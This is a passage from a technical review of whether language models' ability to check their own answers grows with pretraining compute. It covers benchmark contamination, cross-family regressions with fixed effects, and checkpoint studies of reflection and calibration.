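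On trivia questions, by contrast, more compute helped the models recall facts but did not make self-verification more useful. On 3,610 items from Natural Questions, the accuracy of Qwen-2 rose from 13.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 29.1% at 7 billion and 41.5% at 72 billion. Filtering by the multiple-choice check improved these figures by 0.04, 0.79 and 0.28 percentage points. Song and colleagues propose that both giving and recognising an answer depend on whether the model has learned the fact, so checking the answer adds little.

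### How exposure to a fact changes the gap

Davidson and colleagues tested whether models learn to state a fact and to recognise it at the same time. They invented 150 facts about topics such as medicine and politics, so that no model could already have been trained on them. One was that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded training sentences for each fact, then fine-tuned two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 on them. As training went on, they asked the models to supply the fact, to confirm a true statement of it and to reject a false one. The training data contained none of these questions, so it gave the models no practice with the test format.

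All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could supply them. Early on, verification was well above chance while generation was still close to zero. The gap closed as generation caught up, except in the smallest Phi-4 model, which still had a gap at the end. The larger models generally learned faster. Verification probably came first because it only requires choosing between two replies, while supplying a fact requires producing a whole sequence of tokens correctly.

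The gap therefore depends on how often a fact appears in the training data. Suppose a model can verify a fact after five mentions and supply it after 20. Tripling the training text takes a rare fact from three mentions to nine, which opens a gap, and a more common fact from ten to 30, which closes one. The same increase in compute can widen the gap on one set of questions and narrow it on another. A developer could produce the same changes at constant compute by including more or less text on the subject.

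Training loss could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed, so it did not show where this happened. This weakens the case for using pretraining loss in place of compute on the horizontal axis, because two models with similar loss could be at different stages for the facts in a test. The order of the data matters too. When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the models soon could no longer supply the invented ones, but verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score. Loss on the original sentences rose as generation got worse, but it gave little indication of how well the models could still verify the facts.

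Verification scores levelled off at a higher level in the larger models. Since all the models were trained on the same sentences, this is some evidence for an effect of scale. But the two sizes in a family can differ in other ways too. For example, Meta made the smaller Llama 3.2 model by pruning and distillation.

A last experiment replaced the answer to each fact with a new one. The models began giving the new answer but still accepted the old one too, because the training data contained no statement that it was now wrong. A model trained on several years of web text could likewise accept outdated answers, and its false positive rate would then depend partly on how often the facts had changed.

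The two studies measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the lack of any gap on Natural Questions. Davidson and colleagues gave models statements to judge. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, so a model that could recognise the right answer but never produced it had nothing correct to select. A model already finds its own wrong answers plausible, so they may also be harder to reject than false statements from someone else. Davidson and colleagues found a similar order of learning in the public models they tested on real facts, but they taught the invented facts by fine-tuning on short, clear sentences. No one has yet tested this order directly during pretraining.

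### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is easiest to see when a model can continue a test question after seeing only part of it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word. They also used two newer tests that the models were unlikely to have seen, the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench and the 2025 AIME contest.

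| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly from these fragments, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%. Llama's 3.8% completion rate suggests that some questions are easy to complete by guessing, but guessing cannot explain a success rate that falls from over half to zero on newer questions. The Qwen model specialised in mathematics reproduced more than twice as many MATH-500 questions as the other Qwen model, which has the same number of parameters, so the amount of memorisation depended heavily on the training data.

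Wu and colleagues used this finding to explain why reinforcement learning with random rewards had improved Qwen's scores on MATH-500. Part of the apparent gain came from learning the expected format, since the model had scored better without the chat template even before this training. To remove the influence of memory, they generated new arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps. On these problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, but random ones did not.

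Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, repeated the test with partial questions and found the same signs of memorisation in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, but none in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo-2-7B. They also studied a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with misleading rewards. After this training, the model assigned higher probability to the right answers to MATH-500 questions but was worse at predicting the text of the questions. The researchers could raise or lower its performance on the contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening certain neurons. They attribute these results to answers that the base model had stored but did not always give.

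This bears on the evidence for the compute claim because MATH-500 is a subset of the MATH test questions that Song and colleagues used, and Qwen2.5 was one of the model families they tested. Other tests may have the same problem. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues quote Hugging Face's model leaderboard team as reporting that some instruction-tuning datasets had included GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues tested self-verification, but we can infer the likely direction of the bias. A model that remembers answers gets more questions right, which leaves fewer errors to filter out. It can also check solutions without following the reasoning. If it remembers that the answer is 7, it can reject any solution that ends in another number. The table applies the formula for the relative gap to one question, using hypothetical rates of accepting right and wrong answers.

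| Memory of the answer | Accuracy before filtering | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 40% | 16.7 | 33% |
| Partial | 70% | 90% | 10% | 25.5 | 85% |
| Nearly complete | 98% | 99% | 5% | 1.9 | 95% |

The absolute gap first grows and then almost disappears, while the relative gap keeps rising. If larger models remember more of the same training text, contamination will make the relative gap rise too steeply with compute. It could widen or narrow the absolute gap. If developers instead train small models on more benchmark-like mathematics, the bias in the relative gap could reverse.

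A verifier that remembers the right answer can use it to judge another model's solutions as easily as its own, so having every model judge the same answers does not solve this problem. Song and colleagues found that larger verifiers do better with a fixed generator. Memorisation could also explain that result, although there is less direct evidence of it for GSM8K and the older models they used.

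Researchers could test for such memory by showing a verifier a proposed answer and only the first part of the question, which should leave it little basis for judging the answer. If the verifier still ranked right answers above wrong ones on an old benchmark, but not on questions written after its training, it would probably be comparing the answers with ones it had memorized. Measuring the compute trend only on the newer questions would remove most of this advantage, but not the effects of task practice or of training on examples of checking.

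## Comparing model families at equal compute

If pretraining compute alone determined self-verification, models from different families with the same compute would score about the same. Song and colleagues published GSM8K results for 21 base models from six families, enough to check this. The calculations in this section are a reanalysis of their table. Unless stated otherwise, the score is the relative gap after each model keeps only the answers it rated 8 or higher out of 10.

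### Token counts and compute

The 6ND rule requires a token count for each model. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists 2 trillion tokens for every size. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives 7 trillion for the Qwen-2 models used here, except the smallest, which had 12 trillion. *Yi* (01.AI, 2024) reports 3.1 trillion, and 01.AI's model card *Yi 1.5 34B 32K* adds 500 billion for Yi-1.5, for a total of 3.6 trillion.

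The other token counts come from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which lists 15 trillion for Llama-3 and 2.4 to 4 trillion for Qwen-1.5, depending on model size. Yang and colleagues give 3 trillion for Qwen-1.5 as a whole, which would change any one model's compute by at most 25%. The calculations assume that Llama-3.1 8B and 70B were trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama-3.

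### Five models with nearly the same compute

Five of the 21 models used between 7.2 and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOPs. The last three columns give the relative gap, in per cent, for three of the checks.

| Model | Training tokens | FLOPs | GSM8K accuracy | Mark of 8 or more | Yes-or-no verdict | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 15T | 7.2 × 10^23 | 45.7% | 6.16 | 8.51 | 12.55 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 15T | 7.2 × 10^23 | 49.3% | 7.02 | 11.74 | 14.97 |
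| Yi-1.5 34B | 3.6T | 7.3 × 10^23 | 73.7% | 16.69 | 15.02 | 8.89 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 4T | 7.7 × 10^23 | 70.3% | 8.40 | 15.31 | −4.55 |
| Llama-2 70B | 2T | 8.4 × 10^23 | 48.4% | 12.22 | 13.77 | 18.57 |

With the mark out of 10, the scores differ by 10.5 points although compute differs by only 17%. Some of this gap may come from how developers divided the compute between parameters and training tokens. Llama-3 8B had 1,875 tokens per parameter, compared with 29 for Llama-2 70B. If checking depends more on parameters than on tokens, Llama-2 70B should do better, as it does.

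That explanation fails for Yi-1.5 34B and Qwen-1.5 32B, because Yi's relative gap is twice as large as Qwen's even though the two models are close in parameters, tokens and accuracy. But they score almost the same when the verdict is yes or no, so Yi may just be better at using a ten-point scale.

Llama-3 8B used about eleven times as much compute as Qwen-2 1.5B but has a smaller relative gap (6.16% against 9.96%). Their accuracies are similar (46% and 49%), so the relative gap's denominator explains little of this difference. The yes-or-no check again gives a different result, with Llama-3 8B at 8.51% and Qwen-2 1.5B at 4.45%.

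The result is steadier for two models from the same developer. Qwen-2 7B has half the parameters of Qwen-1.5 14B and used slightly less compute, but its relative gap is higher on all eight measures in the table. With the mark out of 10, the gap is 13.73% for Qwen-2 7B and 8.00% for Qwen-1.5 14B. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen-2's training data had better filtering and much more code and mathematics than Qwen-1.5's. The relative gap exaggerates Qwen-2 7B's lead because the model also solves more problems. In absolute terms, filtering answers improved its accuracy by 1.97 points and that of Qwen-1.5 14B by 1.69. At 72 billion parameters, the newer family's relative gap is slightly lower than the older family's, at 14.34% against 14.96%.

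### The rise within each family

The relative gap still rises with compute within families. The last column gives the slope of a line fitted to each family, in points per tenfold increase in compute.

| Family | Sizes | Compute, largest relative to smallest | Smallest model | Largest model | Rise | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 | 7 | 180 times | −0.13 | 14.96 | 15.1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen-2 | 4 | 84 times | 1.58 | 14.34 | 12.8 | 5.4 |
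| Llama-2 | 3 | 10 times | 0.39 | 12.22 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3 | 2 | 9 times | 6.16 | 13.24 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1 | 2 | 9 times | 7.02 | 12.65 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Yi-1.5 | 3 | 6 times | 6.60 | 16.69 | 10.1 | 11.1 |

The 10.5-point spread at equal compute is larger than the whole rise in three of the six families. A model's family can therefore be as informative about its score as a large difference in compute.

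But the largest model scores higher than the smallest in all six families. A family with unusually good data might score higher at every size, but that would not make its largest model better than its smallest. If compute made no difference and chance decided each comparison, all six would come out this way one time in 64. That probability is somewhat higher if Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 are too alike to count as separate evidence.

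The lines for individual families are less reliable. Two families have only two sizes, and a straight line always fits two points exactly. In Qwen-1.5, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 5.50%, below the 4-billion model's 6.92%, despite nearly three times the compute. Raising the cut-off from 8 to 9 widens the gap, with the 7-billion model at −0.35% and the 4-billion model at 8.12%. But with yes-or-no verdicts, the 7-billion model scores higher than the next smaller and next larger models, so the dip seems to depend on the marking scale.

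The choice of check matters even more in the tournament, where the model compares its answers in pairs. With this check, the largest model scores higher than the smallest in only three families. In Llama-3.1, the relative gap falls from 14.97% at 8 billion parameters to −1.03% at 70 billion. Song and colleagues found that scores from different checks generally correlate only weakly, so the change in the order of the models is not surprising.

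The paper's text and table also disagree about the small models. The text gives Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B as examples of models whose gap is zero or negative with nearly every check. The table supports this for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which has a negative gap on six of eight measures, but Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B have positive gaps on seven of eight. Their gains with written checks are below one point, so the trend lines still start low. However, the table does not support a general claim that small models cannot improve by checking themselves.

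### How pooling families can create or reverse a trend

Fitting one line to all the models mixes the effect of compute with differences between families. An invented example with two families, A and B, shows how misleading the result can be. Each score column is a separate scenario.

| Model | Compute | Scores if compute has no effect | Scores if compute helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | 10^22 | 4 | 8 |
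| A, large | 10^23 | 4 | 11 |
| B, small | 10^24 | 10 | 2 |
| B, large | 10^25 | 10 | 5 |

When compute has no effect, neither family improves as compute increases, but a line fitted to all four models rises by 2.4 points per tenfold increase in compute. Family B has both the better recipe and the larger budgets, so the recipe's advantage looks like an effect of compute. When compute helps, both families gain 3 points per tenfold increase, but the line fitted to all four models falls by 1.8 points because the family with the larger budgets has the worse recipe. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

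Pooling questions can hide trends in the same way. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its questions into ten groups by difficulty. As compute increased, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and rose again. The early movements roughly cancelled out, so overall performance looked flat until a threshold and then climbed sharply.

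One of the hard questions was about where heat "doesn't flow from", according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the right option an average probability of 0.18 and gave 0.29 to an option that would be right without the negation. Some of the contrast between easy and hard questions may come from the sorting, because Wu and Lo ranked difficulty by the scores of the same smaller models whose trends they plotted. The relative gap is also an average over easy and hard questions, so it could rise smoothly while the two groups move in opposite directions.

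### Fixed effects, separate slopes and clustered errors

*Family fixed effects* prevent differences in level between families from affecting the slope. Each family f gets its own starting level, α_f, while all families share one slope, β:

V = α_f + β log C + error

Here V is the relative gap and C is pretraining compute. Fitting this equation gives the same slope as subtracting each family's average from its models' scores and log compute, then fitting one line to what remains. In the invented example, the fit gives the correct values, 0 and 3.

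The table applies this and other methods to the 21 real models.

| Method | Points per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One line for all models | 4.9 | 2.6 to 7.1 |
| One line, errors clustered by family | 4.9 | 2.9 to 6.8 |
| Family fixed effects | 6.2 | 4.0 to 8.4 |
| Family fixed effects, errors clustered by family | 6.2 | 4.2 to 8.2 |
| Average of the six separate slopes | 7.9 | 4.7 to 11.1 |

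Fixed effects make the slope steeper because Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 have the most compute on average but low scores for that compute, which flattens the pooled line. At 7.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, the fixed-effects model predicts a relative gap of 6.9% for Llama-3 and 15.3% for Yi-1.5. Making up that difference at the shared slope would take more than 20 times as much compute. Differences between families are therefore large in this table, but they weaken the pooled trend rather than produce it.

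Fixed effects remove only what all the models in a family share, so they cannot correct for training data that varies with model size. In the Qwen-2 family, Alibaba trained the smallest model on a larger, less strictly filtered dataset than the others, which Yang and colleagues say brought no significant improvement in their tests. Counting that model's 12 trillion tokens as 7 trillion would raise the family's compute range from 84-fold to 144-fold and make its line less steep. Fixed effects also do not remove the tendency of the relative gap to grow as accuracy rises, since that happens within families too.

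The *separate slopes* model gives each family its own β_f, so it does not assume that compute helps every family equally. The estimates range from 5.3 to 12.3 points, but the model has twelve coefficients for 21 observations. An F-test of whether the slopes differ gives 0.74, far below the value of about 3.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. The data are too sparse to show whether compute helps Llama-2 more than Qwen-2.

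A separate slope for each family is still worth estimating, because a shared slope can mislead. The fixed-effects slope for the tournament is 6.4 points, close to the slope for the mark out of 10, even though in half the families the largest model does worse than the smallest. The Qwen families cover the widest ranges of compute and carry 78% of the weight in the shared slope.

*Clustered standard errors* change the estimated uncertainty but not the slope. Ordinary standard errors treat the 21 models as independent, but if one family performs poorly with a ten-point scale, all its models may score too low. Clustering allows for any correlation within a family, so the evidence is closer to six observations than 21.

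Clustering usually widens the interval, but here it narrows it slightly. The narrower interval doesn't justify more confidence, because the method tends to understate uncertainty when there are few clusters. Treating Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 as one family, for example, widens the clustered interval for the pooled line to 2.2 to 7.6. Averaging the six separate slopes, a cruder approach that counts each family once, gives the widest interval in the table. All the intervals exclude zero, so the rise on this check is unlikely to be noise.

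### Replacing compute with measured capability

Families differ partly because some gain more ability from each FLOP. Ruan and colleagues handled this by measuring the abilities that pretraining produced. They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They used principal component analysis to find a few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations explained about 97% of the variation, and the first alone, roughly a measure of general ability, explained nearly 80%.

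If S stands for these capability scores and E for a model's error rate on some new task, the method assumes that

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

ln[E / (1 − E)] = α + β · S

The subscript f means that each family converts compute into capability at its own rate, θ_f, and from its own starting level, ν_f. The second equation has no such subscript, so once we know a model's capabilities, its family should make no further difference to its performance on the new task.

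Within most model families, general ability rose almost linearly with log compute. Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and predicted the results of the other 30. On tasks where performance seems to jump with scale, general ability predicted the stronger models' results much better than training FLOPs did. They also published predictions before testing them on 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1 405B.

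To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues convert a model's capability into the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to match it. This puts efficient and inefficient families on one scale. The method also works for closed models whose training compute is unknown. They estimate that 10 to 20 models are enough for a new study. Sloth, another 2024 method, cited in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), also uses skills to predict results on several benchmarks across families.

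The method still allows families to differ in how much compute they need. Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on text written by other models, start to benefit from step-by-step reasoning with less training compute than other families do, but their gains grow more slowly as compute increases. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for contamination or for differences in efficiency within a family, and they did not test self-verification. If families differ in how much their training involved checking answers, two models with equal general ability could still differ in how well they judge their own answers.

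### What holding capability fixed removes

Song and colleagues' table allows a rough check of whether compute still predicts self-verification among equally capable models, using GSM8K accuracy as the measure of capability. Five of the models got between 45% and 51% of the problems right, and their compute differs 15-fold. From least compute to most, their relative gaps are 6.92% (Qwen-1.5 4B), 9.96% (Qwen-2 1.5B), 6.16% (Llama-3 8B), 7.02% (Llama-3.1 8B) and 12.22% (Llama-2 70B). The average gap is 8.4% for the two models with the least compute and 8.5% for the other three.

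The full table gives much the same result. Adding accuracy to the pooled regression cuts the slope from 4.9 points per tenfold increase in compute to 0.6 (95% interval −1.7 to 2.8). Nearly all of the trend is therefore associated with the models' ability to solve the problems.

The trend could be mostly an artefact of the relative gap's denominator. But if better problem solving also improves judgement, accuracy is a mediator, and holding it fixed removes part of compute's effect. The regression cannot distinguish these explanations. Within families, accuracy and log compute correlate at 0.95, so a model with both accuracy and fixed effects gives a slope anywhere from −7.1 to 4.5.

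Building the capability measure from tests other than GSM8K would avoid using the same GSM8K answers on both sides of the equation. Ruan and colleagues took this precaution when they predicted GSM8K results. The mediator problem would remain, because compute also improves performance on the other tests.

Comparing equally capable models can also introduce a new bias. If one model used ten times as much compute as the other, its recipe was probably less efficient, or it would be more capable. Suppose its recipe included less practice at checking answers, which lowers its self-verification score by 3 points, while its extra compute adds 2 points independently of general capability. It will score 1 point lower than the other model, and compute will appear to make self-verification worse.

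## Experiments that hold the training recipe fixed

A regression on released models cannot fully separate compute from other differences between developers. Researchers can instead compare models that share a recipe, either from a single training run or from one team that trained them all the same way. Most of these studies find that more pretraining improves judgement, but the gains are uneven and are small on factual questions.

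### What each design controls

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Two checkpoints from one pretraining run share an architecture and a size, and neither has had any post-training, so they differ mainly in how many tokens they were trained on. But an early checkpoint also differs from a finished model with a smaller compute budget, because training normally ends with smaller and smaller parameter updates that improve the model, and the checkpoint has not been through that phase.

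The training text can also change during a run. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports how well a probe can predict truth from a model's internal activations at different points in the training of OLMo 3, a model family whose checkpoints Ai2 publishes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining, then to 0.105 at the end of the second. That is nearly the same as the 32-billion-parameter model's error at the end of its first stage, 0.103. If the second stage used better text, an analyst who plotted error against compute would wrongly attribute part of the text's effect to compute.

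Generalisation also fluctuates between checkpoints of the same run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), an OLMo 3 checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens generalises better than one from the same run at 4.9 trillion. The researchers selected this pair, so the difference may not be typical. Still, a trend through only three or four checkpoints could easily be due to such fluctuations.

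Training several sizes of model on the same text avoids the problem of unfinished models. The Pythia suite does this with eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and keeps the text in the same order for all of them. Only the number of parameters varies, so comparing the models cannot show the effect of training on more tokens. Larger models also memorise more of the shared text and may learn more from the examples in a prompt.

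A third option is to give different checkpoints identical post-training, which should help early ones follow the checking instructions. However, the same training can benefit some checkpoints much more than others. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning to successive checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, this training raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to 18%. For some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, though, it failed with certain random seeds, and the main results omit those runs, which makes the early checkpoints look better than they were. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning helps less once pretraining has covered most of the relevant problems.

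None of these designs holds constant the answers being checked. If each checkpoint or model size checks its own answers, later checkpoints and larger models still have fewer and subtler errors to detect.

### Four sizes of one model

The earliest evidence of this kind comes from Kadavath and colleagues, whose four models had the same architecture and were trained on the same number of tokens from the same dataset. The models answered trivia questions, arithmetic problems, GSM8K problems and programming tasks, and filled in the last word of passages from the Lambada dataset. The researchers then showed each model one of its own answers with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and took the probability it assigned to "(A) True" as P(True).

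Showing the model five of its own answers before asking it to judge one of them helped on short answers, but less on code and GSM8K. Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt mostly improved calibration and did little for AUROC. Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%.

Judgement improved with model size in almost all cases, but some measures of it are more convincing than others. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were more accurate than answers overall, and this difference grew with size. It would grow even without better judgement if a model went from solving almost no problems to solving half of them, because the filter would have more correct answers to keep. The Brier score, by contrast, can hide an improvement in judgement. On arithmetic, code and GSM8K, it did not improve steadily with size because the small models were nearly always wrong and could score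 well by calling every answer false.

AUROC avoids both faults, and Kadavath and colleagues used it in a test where models of each size judged answers from the other sizes. Larger models judged the same answers better, and Song and colleagues later found the same result with a fixed generator. For every evaluator, smaller models' answers were easier to judge. Self-evaluation still improved with size, so the gain in judgement outweighed the extra difficulty of the larger models' answers.

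"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes fine-tuning models of different sizes to predict, before seeing any answer, whether they would get a trivia question right. The larger models transferred this skill better to arithmetic, code and Lambada, which were not part of the fine-tuning. Giving every size the same fine-tuning task therefore did not remove the advantage of size.

However, on programming tasks, the variety of a model's answers became a worse sign of ignorance as models got larger, because the larger ones wrote many different correct programs. The researchers had tried this signal because a model that knows an answer might be expected to give it consistently.

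These results are good evidence that larger models are better at judging their own answers, at least across a 65-fold range of sizes in one series of models. They do not show whether training on more tokens has the same effect, and because Anthropic did not release the models, outsiders cannot repeat the tests with newer questions.

### Reflection in OLMo 2 checkpoints

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025), the largest checkpoint study, tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo 2: 19 with 7 billion parameters, 10 with 13 billion and 11 with 32 billion. All 40 come from the first stage of pretraining, so a change of data late in pretraining cannot explain the results.

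Essential AI's researchers gave each checkpoint a question followed by reasoning that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. In the test they call situational reflection, other language models had inserted the error, for instance by changing one operation in a GSM8K solution. In the self-reflection test, the reasoning was the model's own failed attempt. The questions came from BBH, GSM8K, GSM8K-Platinum (a cleaned version of GSM8K), TriviaQA, and two forms of CruxEval, which asks for the input or the output of a short Python function.

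The score is the share of questions that the model ends up answering correctly. A separate measure, explicit reflection, is the share of responses that openly acknowledge a mistake, whether or not the final answer is right. DeepSeek-V3 flagged these responses. Compared with human labels, at least 95% of its flags were correct, but it missed 25% to 40% of the responses that contained explicit reflection.

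The table gives the correlation of each measure with the logarithm of pretraining compute. The "any recovery" columns show how many of the 40 checkpoints reached the right answer at least once.

| Dataset | Planted errors: accuracy | Planted: explicit reflection | Planted: any recovery | Own errors: accuracy | Own: explicit reflection | Own: any recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.73 | 0.77 | 40 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 35 |
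| CruxEval, input | 0.70 | 0.67 | 31 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 21 |
| CruxEval, output | 0.72 | 0.78 | 40 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 22 |
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.84 | 40 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 28 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 0.84 | 0.85 | 40 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 26 |
| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.49 | 40 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 22 |
| Average or total | 0.76 | 0.73 | 231 of 240 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 154 of 240 |

The headline correlation of 0.76 applies only to planted errors. For the models' own errors, whose detection is closer to self-verification, the correlation averages 0.36 and is close to zero on TriviaQA.

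Part of that difference comes from the test. The self-reflection sets contain only questions that every checkpoint of a given size got wrong, so they exclude any problem that the later checkpoints had learned to solve. The sets are also small, with 41 to 988 questions, against 605 to 9,070 for planted errors. Set size affects the counts of 231 and 154, because a checkpoint that recovers on 1% of questions has a 66% chance of showing no recovery on 41 questions but will almost certainly show at least one on 9,070.

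### Whether recovery shows error detection

The study counts every correct answer after a planted error as reflection, including answers that never mention the error. A model that ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem from scratch would get full credit. Since later checkpoints solve more problems, they would score higher even if they were no better at detecting errors.

The researchers' own experiment with the prompt helps to show how much room there is for this. On GSM8K-Platinum, they compared "Wait," with no added word and with the sentence "Wait, I made a mistake". They found that accuracy with "Wait," closely followed

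accuracy = e × b + (1 − e) × a

where e is the rate of explicit reflection, b the accuracy when the prompt admits the mistake, and a the accuracy without any added word, counting only answers that do not mention an error. Suppose that an early checkpoint has e = 0.2, b = 0.2 and a = 0.05. Its accuracy is 8%. If b and a triple because the model has become better at mathematics, accuracy rises to 24% with no change in how often the model notices an error.

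In the real results e also rose, which counts against the simplest version of this objection. On GSM8K, the share of answers that were correct and acknowledged a mistake had a correlation of 0.86 with log compute. The correlation was 0.01 for the share that were correct and did not acknowledge a mistake. But this second share is calculated over all questions, so it has less room to grow as acknowledgements become more common.

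A rise in e is also ambiguous, because the reasoning in every prompt was wrong. A model that always wrote "I made a mistake" would have a perfect rate of explicit reflection without being able to tell good reasoning from bad. Adding prompts with correct reasoning would reveal false alarms. When the models worked from their own errors on GSM8K, explicit reflection rose strongly with compute (0.75) but accuracy barely rose (0.26), which suggests that expressing doubt and correcting an error are quite separate. Kang and colleagues similarly found that raising the share of fine-tuning solutions with a genuine correction from 0% to 100% did not make the model any more likely to correct a wrong answer.

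A smaller test in the same study comes closer to separating the possible explanations. The researchers compared the probabilities that models assigned to the right and wrong final answers after misleading reasoning on GSM8K-Platinum. The wrong answer remained more likely at all three model sizes, but its advantage shrank during pretraining and almost vanished in some checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model. More pretraining compute seems to make models less influenced by bad reasoning, though better mathematical ability could have the same effect.

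The correlations also don't separate the effect of model size from that of training length. By the 6ND rule, the 13 checkpoints with the least compute are all 7-billion-parameter models, and the seven with the most are all 32-billion ones. Comparing recovery rates between checkpoints that differ in size but have nearly the same compute could separate the two effects without new training. The 7-billion-parameter model at 3.9 trillion tokens and the 13-billion one at 2 trillion form one such pair, and the 13-billion one at 4.5 trillion and the 32-billion one at 1.7 trillion form another.

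### Confidence during pretraining

Other studies of models with a shared recipe measure confidence. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested all eight Pythia sizes and a series of checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model. When the models predicted ordinary text, calibration error was below 0.1 at every size, and it levelled off early in training while accuracy kept rising. This fits the argument by Nakkiran and colleagues that standard pretraining produces calibration by itself.

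On MMLU, calibration error fell steadily with model size, although every model scored close to chance. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of their limits. But confidence also fell with size, and a simpler explanation is that it moved closer to the 25% accuracy expected from guessing among four options. The result is therefore weak evidence that larger models are better at telling their correct answers from their incorrect ones.

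More training can make a model worse. Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested the eight Pythia sizes at eight points in training in *Emergent Inabilities?* and found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell as model size and the number of training tokens increased, with a faster decline in the larger models. They did not test verification, but a model that assigns a higher probability to a popular misconception may well accept it when checking an answer.

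*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test of self-verification at a fixed recipe. The researchers tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and 32B and of Marin 8B, another open model, on questions from TriviaQA and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. One measure of confidence was self-consistency, the total probability that the model gave to all wordings of its top answer. For the other, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 5,000 questions from each dataset to rate their own answers from 0 to 9. They left out ratings without this training because base models gave poor ones.

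Wang and colleagues noticed that a high AUROC can be misleading. When they used an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers to predict whether later checkpoints' answers were correct, the AUROC still exceeded 0.8, because much the same questions stay easy or hard throughout training. To remove this effect, they built contrast sets of questions that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong. The contrast score is the share of these questions on which the checkpoint with the right answer is more confident, minus the share on which it is less confident. Guessing and the reused confidence both score 0, and perfect discrimination scores 1.

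| Confidence measure and questions | AUROC, 7B | AUROC, 32B | Contrast score, 7B | Contrast score, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, TriviaQA | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.297 | 0.362 |
| Self-consistency, Jeopardy | 0.873 | 0.893 | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| Trained rating, TriviaQA | 0.890 | 0.898 | 0.379 | 0.384 |
| Trained rating, Jeopardy | 0.888 | 0.894 | 0.506 | 0.475 |

When the two models get equal training in rating answers, the larger model's AUROC is higher by less than 0.01, about as much as sampling error could produce with 5,000 questions. The larger model also has no consistent advantage on the contrast score, though the two models have different contrast sets.

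The researchers also trained two pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model to rate their own answers. On TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.860 for the checkpoint taken after 10% of pretraining and 0.885 for the final one. Pretraining compute rose tenfold between them, while architecture, developer and practice on the task stayed the same. The gain of 0.025 comes from a single random seed, and some of it may reflect question difficulty.

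Compute may still affect judgement substantially despite these small differences. Each model rated its own answers, so the 32-billion-parameter model and the final checkpoint probably faced errors that were harder to detect. Factual recall is also the kind of task on which Song and colleagues found no useful gap.

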